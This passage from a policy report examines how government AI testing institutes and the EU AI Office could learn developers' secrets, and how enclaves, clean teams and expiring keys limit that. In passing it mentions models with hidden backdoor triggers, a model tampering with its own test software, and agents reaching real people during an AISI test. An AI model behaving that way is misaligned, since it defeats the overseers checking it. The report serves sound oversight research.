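Governments have faced this accusation before. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative, the president's chief trade negotiator, published an investigation into China's treatment of foreign technology. Foreign companies often needed official approval to invest or sell a product in China. The investigators described reviews in which officials demanded sensitive technical details and showed them to panels of outside experts, some of whom had links to the applicant's Chinese competitors. Companies that refused to share the details could not get approval.

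The Trade Representative's office drew on hearings, written submissions and business surveys. It said many companies would not complain openly because they feared retaliation. That is a plausible reason for the lack of named cases, but without names outsiders can't check most of the allegations.

The survey figures measure something broader than leaks from panels. In the US-China Business Council's 2017 survey, 19% of responding members said someone had asked them to transfer technology to China in the previous year. Of those companies, about two-thirds said a Chinese company had asked during business negotiations, a third named a central government body and a quarter named a local one (companies could give more than one answer). So only about 6% of all respondents reported a request from the central government. The question did not cover whether an expert on a panel had passed a secret to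 a competitor, which a company might never discover.

China rejected the findings, saying in a September 2018 white paper that its laws did not force foreign companies to transfer technology and that the companies did so through voluntary contracts.

In 2019 China amended its licensing law anyway, so that officials could not make a technology transfer a condition of approval and people taking part in expert reviews could not disclose applicants' trade secrets without their consent. In its January 2020 trade agreement with the United States, China also promised to demand no more confidential information than a review needed, and to keep that information from any outside expert who competed with the company or had a financial interest in the result. These changes don't prove that leaks happened, since China was negotiating under tariff pressure, but they show what the United States thought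 a trustworthy review required. The published terms of CAISI's own agreements contain no equivalent rule.

| | Chinese panels, as the US described them | AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company say no? | Only by giving up the approval | Yes | Not to a formal demand, without risking a fine |
| What it hands over | Technical details of its product | Model access and material on safeguards | Technical documentation, and model access that can extend to source code |
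| Who reviews it | Officials and outside experts | The institute's staff | Officials and appointed independent experts |
| Protection against competitors | China agreed to a ban in 2020 | Civil service rules and unpublished agreements | The law requires experts to be independent of AI providers |

AISI looks least like the Chinese case, because a developer can refuse to take part, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, responded to the episode by saying that an institute that relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Compulsory tests would be more complete, but they would also bring Britain closer to the arrangement that American companies complained about in China.

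### What the EU AI Act demands and protects

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can already require the developer of a general-purpose model to hand over the technical documentation that the Act obliges it to keep, plus any further information needed to check compliance. The Commission must state its legal basis and purpose, and set a deadline.

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole EU. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can then demand access to the model through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever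 is higher.

The Act protects developers in several ways that the Chinese system, as the Americans described it, did not. The experts must be independent of any AI provider and publish a declaration of interests. Under Article 78, everyone involved in applying the Act must respect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, and must secure it and delete it once they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for.

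Article 78 does much more to stop officials from disclosing a company's information than to stop them from using it. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, lets the Commission use the information it collects under that law only for that law's purposes, and EU competition law has a similar rule. Article 78 has no such explicit limit. An official who sent an American company's file to Mistral would clearly break the AI Act. It would be much harder to catch an official who read the file, noticed that the company had solved a problem with far less computing power than Europeans assumed, and steered a research grant accordingly. A developer could argue that the duty to delete data implies a limit on its use, but a court would have to agree.

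Article 78 also lets the Commission share a developer's confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have signed suitable confidentiality agreements.

Britain has no single published law that sets out such powers and protections. AISI's staff are subject to the civil service rules, and developers have private agreements with the institute. A company may therefore have negotiated stronger terms than Article 78 offers, but its competitors and the public can't see them.

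### No documented case, and the same question in Washington

No public evidence shows that AISI, CAISI, the EU AI Office or any other government body that tests AI has passed a developer's secrets to a company its government supports. The evidence for the fear is motive, opportunity and a disputed Chinese precedent, which involved a very different kind of review.

A useful remark in a feedback meeting would leave no trace, so Britain's incentives are better evidence than the lack of known cases. In the Lords, Lord Tarassenko asked whether Britain should follow Italy, the Netherlands and Switzerland in building its own language model. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* records the minister's reply that language models fell within the remit of the government's Sovereign AI Unit but that its priority was access to the best models. Those models are American, and OpenAI and Anthropic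 are also giving up to £200 million in credits to Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab. If AISI were caught helping Cosine with OpenAI's secrets, Britain would risk losing both the access and the credits for a small improvement to a model that would probably still be far behind.

American developers have more reason to ask the question about their own government, which has several champions and can quickly change its preferences among them. In January 2025 President Trump announced OpenAI's Stargate data-centre venture at the White House. That July the Pentagon agreed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and within a year it had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk.

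If CAISI's findings about one company reached a favoured rival, the harm could be greater than if the same happened in Britain. A British start-up that learned how Anthropic's safeguards work would still be far from competing with Anthropic, whereas OpenAI or xAI could use the same knowledge within weeks.

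## Ways to test a model while learning less about it

A developer can't see what officials do with its information, so some researchers are looking for ways to give testers less of it. In March 2026 CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes open-source software that lets people compute on data they can't see. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the questions must stay confidential.

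NIST did not name a developer, model or test. Its only example, measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity, suggests that CAISI was thinking about confidential workplace data as well as dangerous capabilities. The evidence on whether such tests work comes from trials that OpenMined ran with AISI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and others.

### How a double-blind test works

OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets a developer and a tester combine a secret model with secret questions on a computer that neither can look inside. The computer contains a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted so that even the machine's owner can't read it. The chip creates a new encryption key each time the enclave starts and destroys the key when the enclave stops.

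Encryption doesn't help if the software inside the enclave sends the data somewhere else. Each party therefore needs proof of which software is running, called attestation. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the software. The chip signs these fingerprints with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into it. Each party can build the same software from its public source code, compute the fingerprints itself, and send its data only if they match the chip's.

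Two millionaires could use such a machine to find out who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They would agree on a short program, check that the enclave was running it, and each send in a number. An AI test is harder because the parties also have secret code, such as the code that runs a model, which reveals its architecture. PySyft lets each party black out parts of its code. The enclave allows those parts to call only functions from an agreed list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and none of these functions can send data out.

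A test then runs as follows:

1. The developer prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The tester prepares the questions and the code for the evaluation.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave, usually from a cloud company. Whoever rents it can switch it off but gets no other special powers.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed fingerprints and checks them.
4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party can upload a fake model or fake questions for the other to practise on.
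5. Each party uploads its real material and its code through an encrypted connection.
6. Each party reads what it can see of the other's code and approves or rejects it. Nothing runs until both have approved.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever party or parties they agreed on. It then shuts down.

According to Trask and colleagues, a cloud company would have to collude with the chipmaker to break these protections.

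### The trials so far

| Date | Participants, besides OpenMined | Model | Questions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Anthropic and AISI | GPT-2, a public model standing in for Anthropic's | Five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset | The test ran, with no real secrets at stake |
| 2026 | Google DeepMind, AVERI and MLCommons | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private prompts on weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other hazards | The test ran, but no scores were in the technical report |
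| 2026 | Google DeepMind and Singapore's AI Safety Institute | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Private prompts on harmful content in Singapore's context | The test ran, but no scores were in the technical report |

Most of the time in the 2024 trial went to people writing and approving the test. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, even with everyone on the same call. The computers needed only 71 seconds of that to move the files, run the test and return the result.

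Google DeepMind announced the 2026 trials on 27 August. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI companies, used prompts that MLCommons, an industry group that makes benchmarks, had never shown to any model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares a model that has already seen the test prompts to a student who sees the exam questions in advance. Trask and colleagues cite a study that found leaked benchmark data in the training of about half of the 31 models it examined.

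OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that the evaluators couldn't see Gemini's weights and that Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the answers. Several details weaken the second claim. The model depended on some of Google's private code, which would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so AVERI accepted that it couldn't have all of the code inspected. Outsiders also couldn't fully rebuild the enclave's operating system to check its fingerprint, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation report. Google owned the model, ran the cloud and supplied part of the proof, so the evaluators still had to trust it to some extent. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud, which was separate from the parties, but a government would find few large cloud companies that don't also develop AI.

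The 2026 trials protected the evaluators more than the developer. The weights stayed on Google's cloud, as they would have in an ordinary test over a network connection, and AVERI's staff still received and graded the model's answers. AISI and CAISI don't normally receive weights either, so a test of this kind would mostly stop the developer from reading the government's questions. It would do less to limit what the government learns about the model.

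Testing in a classified facility might require a developer to send its weights to a government machine. An enclave on that machine could in principle keep the weights unreadable. But the agency would have the hardware in its possession, and researchers have broken earlier enclaves by exploiting side channels (clues such as timing or power use) and by deliberately causing faults in the chip. A foreign developer might also worry that the companies that make the chips, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, might cooperate with an American agency, since all three are American.

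None of the trials involved a model of the size governments most want to test. The 2026 trials used one Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 13 of these chips just to hold the parameters. The 2024 team warned that when many chips work together, the timing of messages between them could reveal proprietary information. The encryption itself slows the chip by less than 5%.

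Commercial services already use the same technique. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a list of the approved versions of the model, the software and the hidden instructions. With a similar list, an institute could check that customers later received the same model it tested.

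### What the results still reveal

How much a tester can infer depends on what the enclave releases. The number of correct answers to 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible values, so it carries less than ten bits of information. A single answer of 1,000 tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, can carry up to about 17,000 bits. Releasing only the score would therefore defeat the attacks that recover a model's width, which need thousands of outputs. It would also limit code written to smuggle out facts about the weights to less than ten bits per run.

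However, estimating a model's size from its knowledge of obscure facts requires little more than a score. Someone at an institute could run that test inside an enclave, and the developer wouldn't know that the questions were about minor museums. Developers' logs are one of the main protections against such attempts, and a double-blind test removes them. The developer could still limit the number of questions and tokens, which would rule out a method that uses as many tokens as NightVision, but not this much shorter test.

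Releasing only a score also makes the test worse. In the earlier notes-file example, an evaluator who saw only the score would have reported 20 solved challenges instead of 29 and underestimated the danger. AVERI's staff avoided this problem by grading the answers themselves, which meant they saw everything the model wrote.

A second AI model could also read the transcripts inside the enclave and release only a summary, for example that the tested model lost track of its notes in 12 of 30 failures. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) suggests using AI to summarise or analyse material too sensitive to share directly. The summariser could make mistakes, and an evaluator who couldn't read the original transcripts would have trouble noticing them.

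The British government has tried a further control on population statistics. Government Digital Service's *Using privacy enhancing technologies to enable international data sharing* (2025) describes a pilot in which an enclave summed figures from two sites, added random noise to each total and hid any result below five. At the pilot's setting, the noise on a simple count is larger than three only about 5% of the time. Noise on that scale would hardly affect a score out of 1,000, but it could badly distort a small test. The cutoff of five would have hidden AISI's first result for Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, which was 3 of 10. This kind of noise is designed to hide individual records, such as the answer to one question, so it wouldn't hide the overall score that a rival wants to know.

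### Approval and the power to block a test

A developer can already cancel an access key, but it doesn't normally approve each piece of test code in advance. Under PySyft's rules it does, and it can reject code it finds awkward or ask for another week to review it. Some objections would be genuine, because the developer has to make sure the code can't copy its weights. An institute would find it hard to tell careful review from stalling.

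If the developer also rents the machine, it can switch the machine off during a test that is going badly. The institute or a third party could rent it instead. The 2024 trial gave both sides a log of every action in the project, which could help in a dispute over who delayed a test. An institute could also agree on a deadline for objections beforehand and publish how many tests the developer rejected.

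Brundage and colleagues note that developers can already influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They want auditors to choose their own measures, and companies to have a formal chance to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Joint approval of code makes it harder for auditors to choose their own measures.

Approval also slows elicitation. An evaluator might try 40 versions of a scaffold in a week. If each took as long to approve as the test in the 2024 trial, the approvals would take nearly 19 hours of joint calls. AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The parties could approve a general tool once and let the evaluator change its settings freely, but a more flexible tool is harder to check for ways to leak the model.

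Cyber tests are especially hard to run in an enclave because the model needs something to attack. AISI would have to put its simulated network inside the enclave or open a connection to it, and the design tries to avoid such connections. But that restriction would also have blocked the open internet access that let agents reach real people in AISI's July accident. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could halt a model that tampered with its own test software, because the fingerprints would no longer match. For that to work, the chip would have to keep taking fingerprints during the test, not just as the software loads.

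### Visiting the developer and examining the model's internals

Evaluators can also test the model at the developer's site, using the company's machines and leaving the documents and transcripts behind. Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format in 2025 but considered it unfeasible for the time being. Testing on site protects the developer's files well, but the evaluators have to bring their questions into the company's building. That would be difficult if the questions were classified and the company's staff had no clearance.

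A remote version can go deeper than black-box testing. Tlaie and Farrell describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run arbitrary processes on the model without copying its parameters. With this access, evaluators could run tests that questions alone can't replace:

- They could add a chosen direction to the model's activations to make it more or less cautious, then measure how its answers change.
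- They could study gradients, which measure how sensitive the model's output is to small changes, to find a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave.

Tlaie and Farrell compare relying on black-box tests to doing biology without a microscope.

Activations can reveal a lot about a model. The hidden vector is one set of activations, so anyone who sees it can read off the model's width, which cost Carlini and colleagues up to $800 in queries to find. An enclave could run the analysis and release only a verdict, such as whether it found a trigger. Enclaves would help developers most here, because an institute could examine the model's internals without taking a copy of them. The technique isn't ready, though. The researcher in the 2024 trial could see the model's whole architecture, and in 2026 Trask and colleagues still listed hiding it as future work.

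Brundage and colleagues propose controlling who sees the secrets. Part of the audit team would read certain material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Companies negotiating a merger similarly put documents in a clean room, where only a "clean team" can read them and no one can make copies. The team reports its conclusions to colleagues but not the details. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers.

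A testing institute could use clean teams to keep one developer's methods away from the people who test its rivals. But CAISI probably has about 30 staff, and a team of four for each of its five developers would take up 20 of them. Colleagues outside a team would have trouble checking its conclusions, and a member who left would take the details with them. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between AI companies and auditing jobs, to keep auditors independent. The wait would also give some of the details time to go out of date.

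Their main aim is to give auditors more access, with better protection. They define four levels of assurance, and say the top two aren't yet feasible. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest, auditors can rule out significant deception. An institute that saw only scores and summaries would learn less about the company's secrets, but it would also be easier to mislead.

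### Keys that expire

Institutes can use cheaper protections for the ordinary tests they run now. In the RUSI report on outside evaluators, Hurel and colleagues recommend technical, procedural and contractual controls, sorted by risk, and make the developer, the evaluator or both responsible for each one. Their principles include giving people only the access their task requires (least privilege), limiting how long access lasts, collecting as little data as possible, and assuming that an intruder is already inside.

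In a government test, least privilege would mean that the access key worked only for named testers and only on one version of one model. A time limit would make the key stop working on an agreed date, even if nobody remembered to cancel it.

The incidents that Hurel and colleagues describe show why these rules are needed. In August 2025, thieves stole digital passes from a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer databases, and used them to take large amounts of data, mainly to look for more credentials. An Anthropic contractor left online a publicly accessible folder of guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning the company's AI, though there is no evidence that anyone misused it. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers. The complete model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network, and Meta had no way to take those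 copies back.

Time limits weaken safety testing, since an institute whose key has expired can't check whether a fix works or rerun a surprising test. A developer that can revoke a key at any moment can also end an investigation it dislikes. The agreement could require the developer to give a reason for revoking a key and restore access within a set time, unless it had evidence of theft.

### Which safeguard closes which route

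Most of these measures protect against intruders or inference from queries:

| Measure | Route it narrows | What still gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave with attestation | Intrusion, because weights and questions stay unreadable | Whatever is in the results |
| Releasing only an agreed score | Inference from queries, and theft of transcripts | The score, and a rough size estimate if someone chooses the questions for it |
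| Noise and hidden small counts | Inference about single questions | The overall result |
| On-site testing or a clean room | Intrusion at the institute | What visitors remember |
| Clean teams | People carrying know-how between rivals' tests | What members take to their next job |
| Cooling-off periods | People moving to a competitor | Methods that stay useful after the wait |
| Narrow keys that expire | Intrusion with stolen credentials | Whatever a thief does while the key works |
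| Redacted public reports | Publication | The full version, which officials keep |
| Contractual limits on use | Onward use by the state | Uses that leave no trace |

Encryption does little to protect know-how. If an evaluator learns inside an enclave that a model works better with a notes file, the evaluator will still know this after the enclave deletes its files. Hiding the transcripts would stop the evaluator from learning it, but would also make the test worse.

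Encryption does even less to limit who learns a correct finding. In PySyft the parties choose who receives the result, so an enclave could send a score to AISI's cyber team and nobody else. But the enclave couldn't stop the team from briefing a minister, and AISI exists partly to give such briefings. If the parties sent the result only to the developer, the government couldn't pass it on or act on it.

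Only rules can limit what officials do with a finding once they have it. An agreement could forbid an institute from using a company's results for procurement, export control or industrial policy without telling the company first. The executive order of June 2026 mentions limits on use, but the public can't read the terms that put them into practice. A company that suspected a breach would struggle to prove it, because officials could usually say they had learned the same thing from the published results or from using the model themselves.
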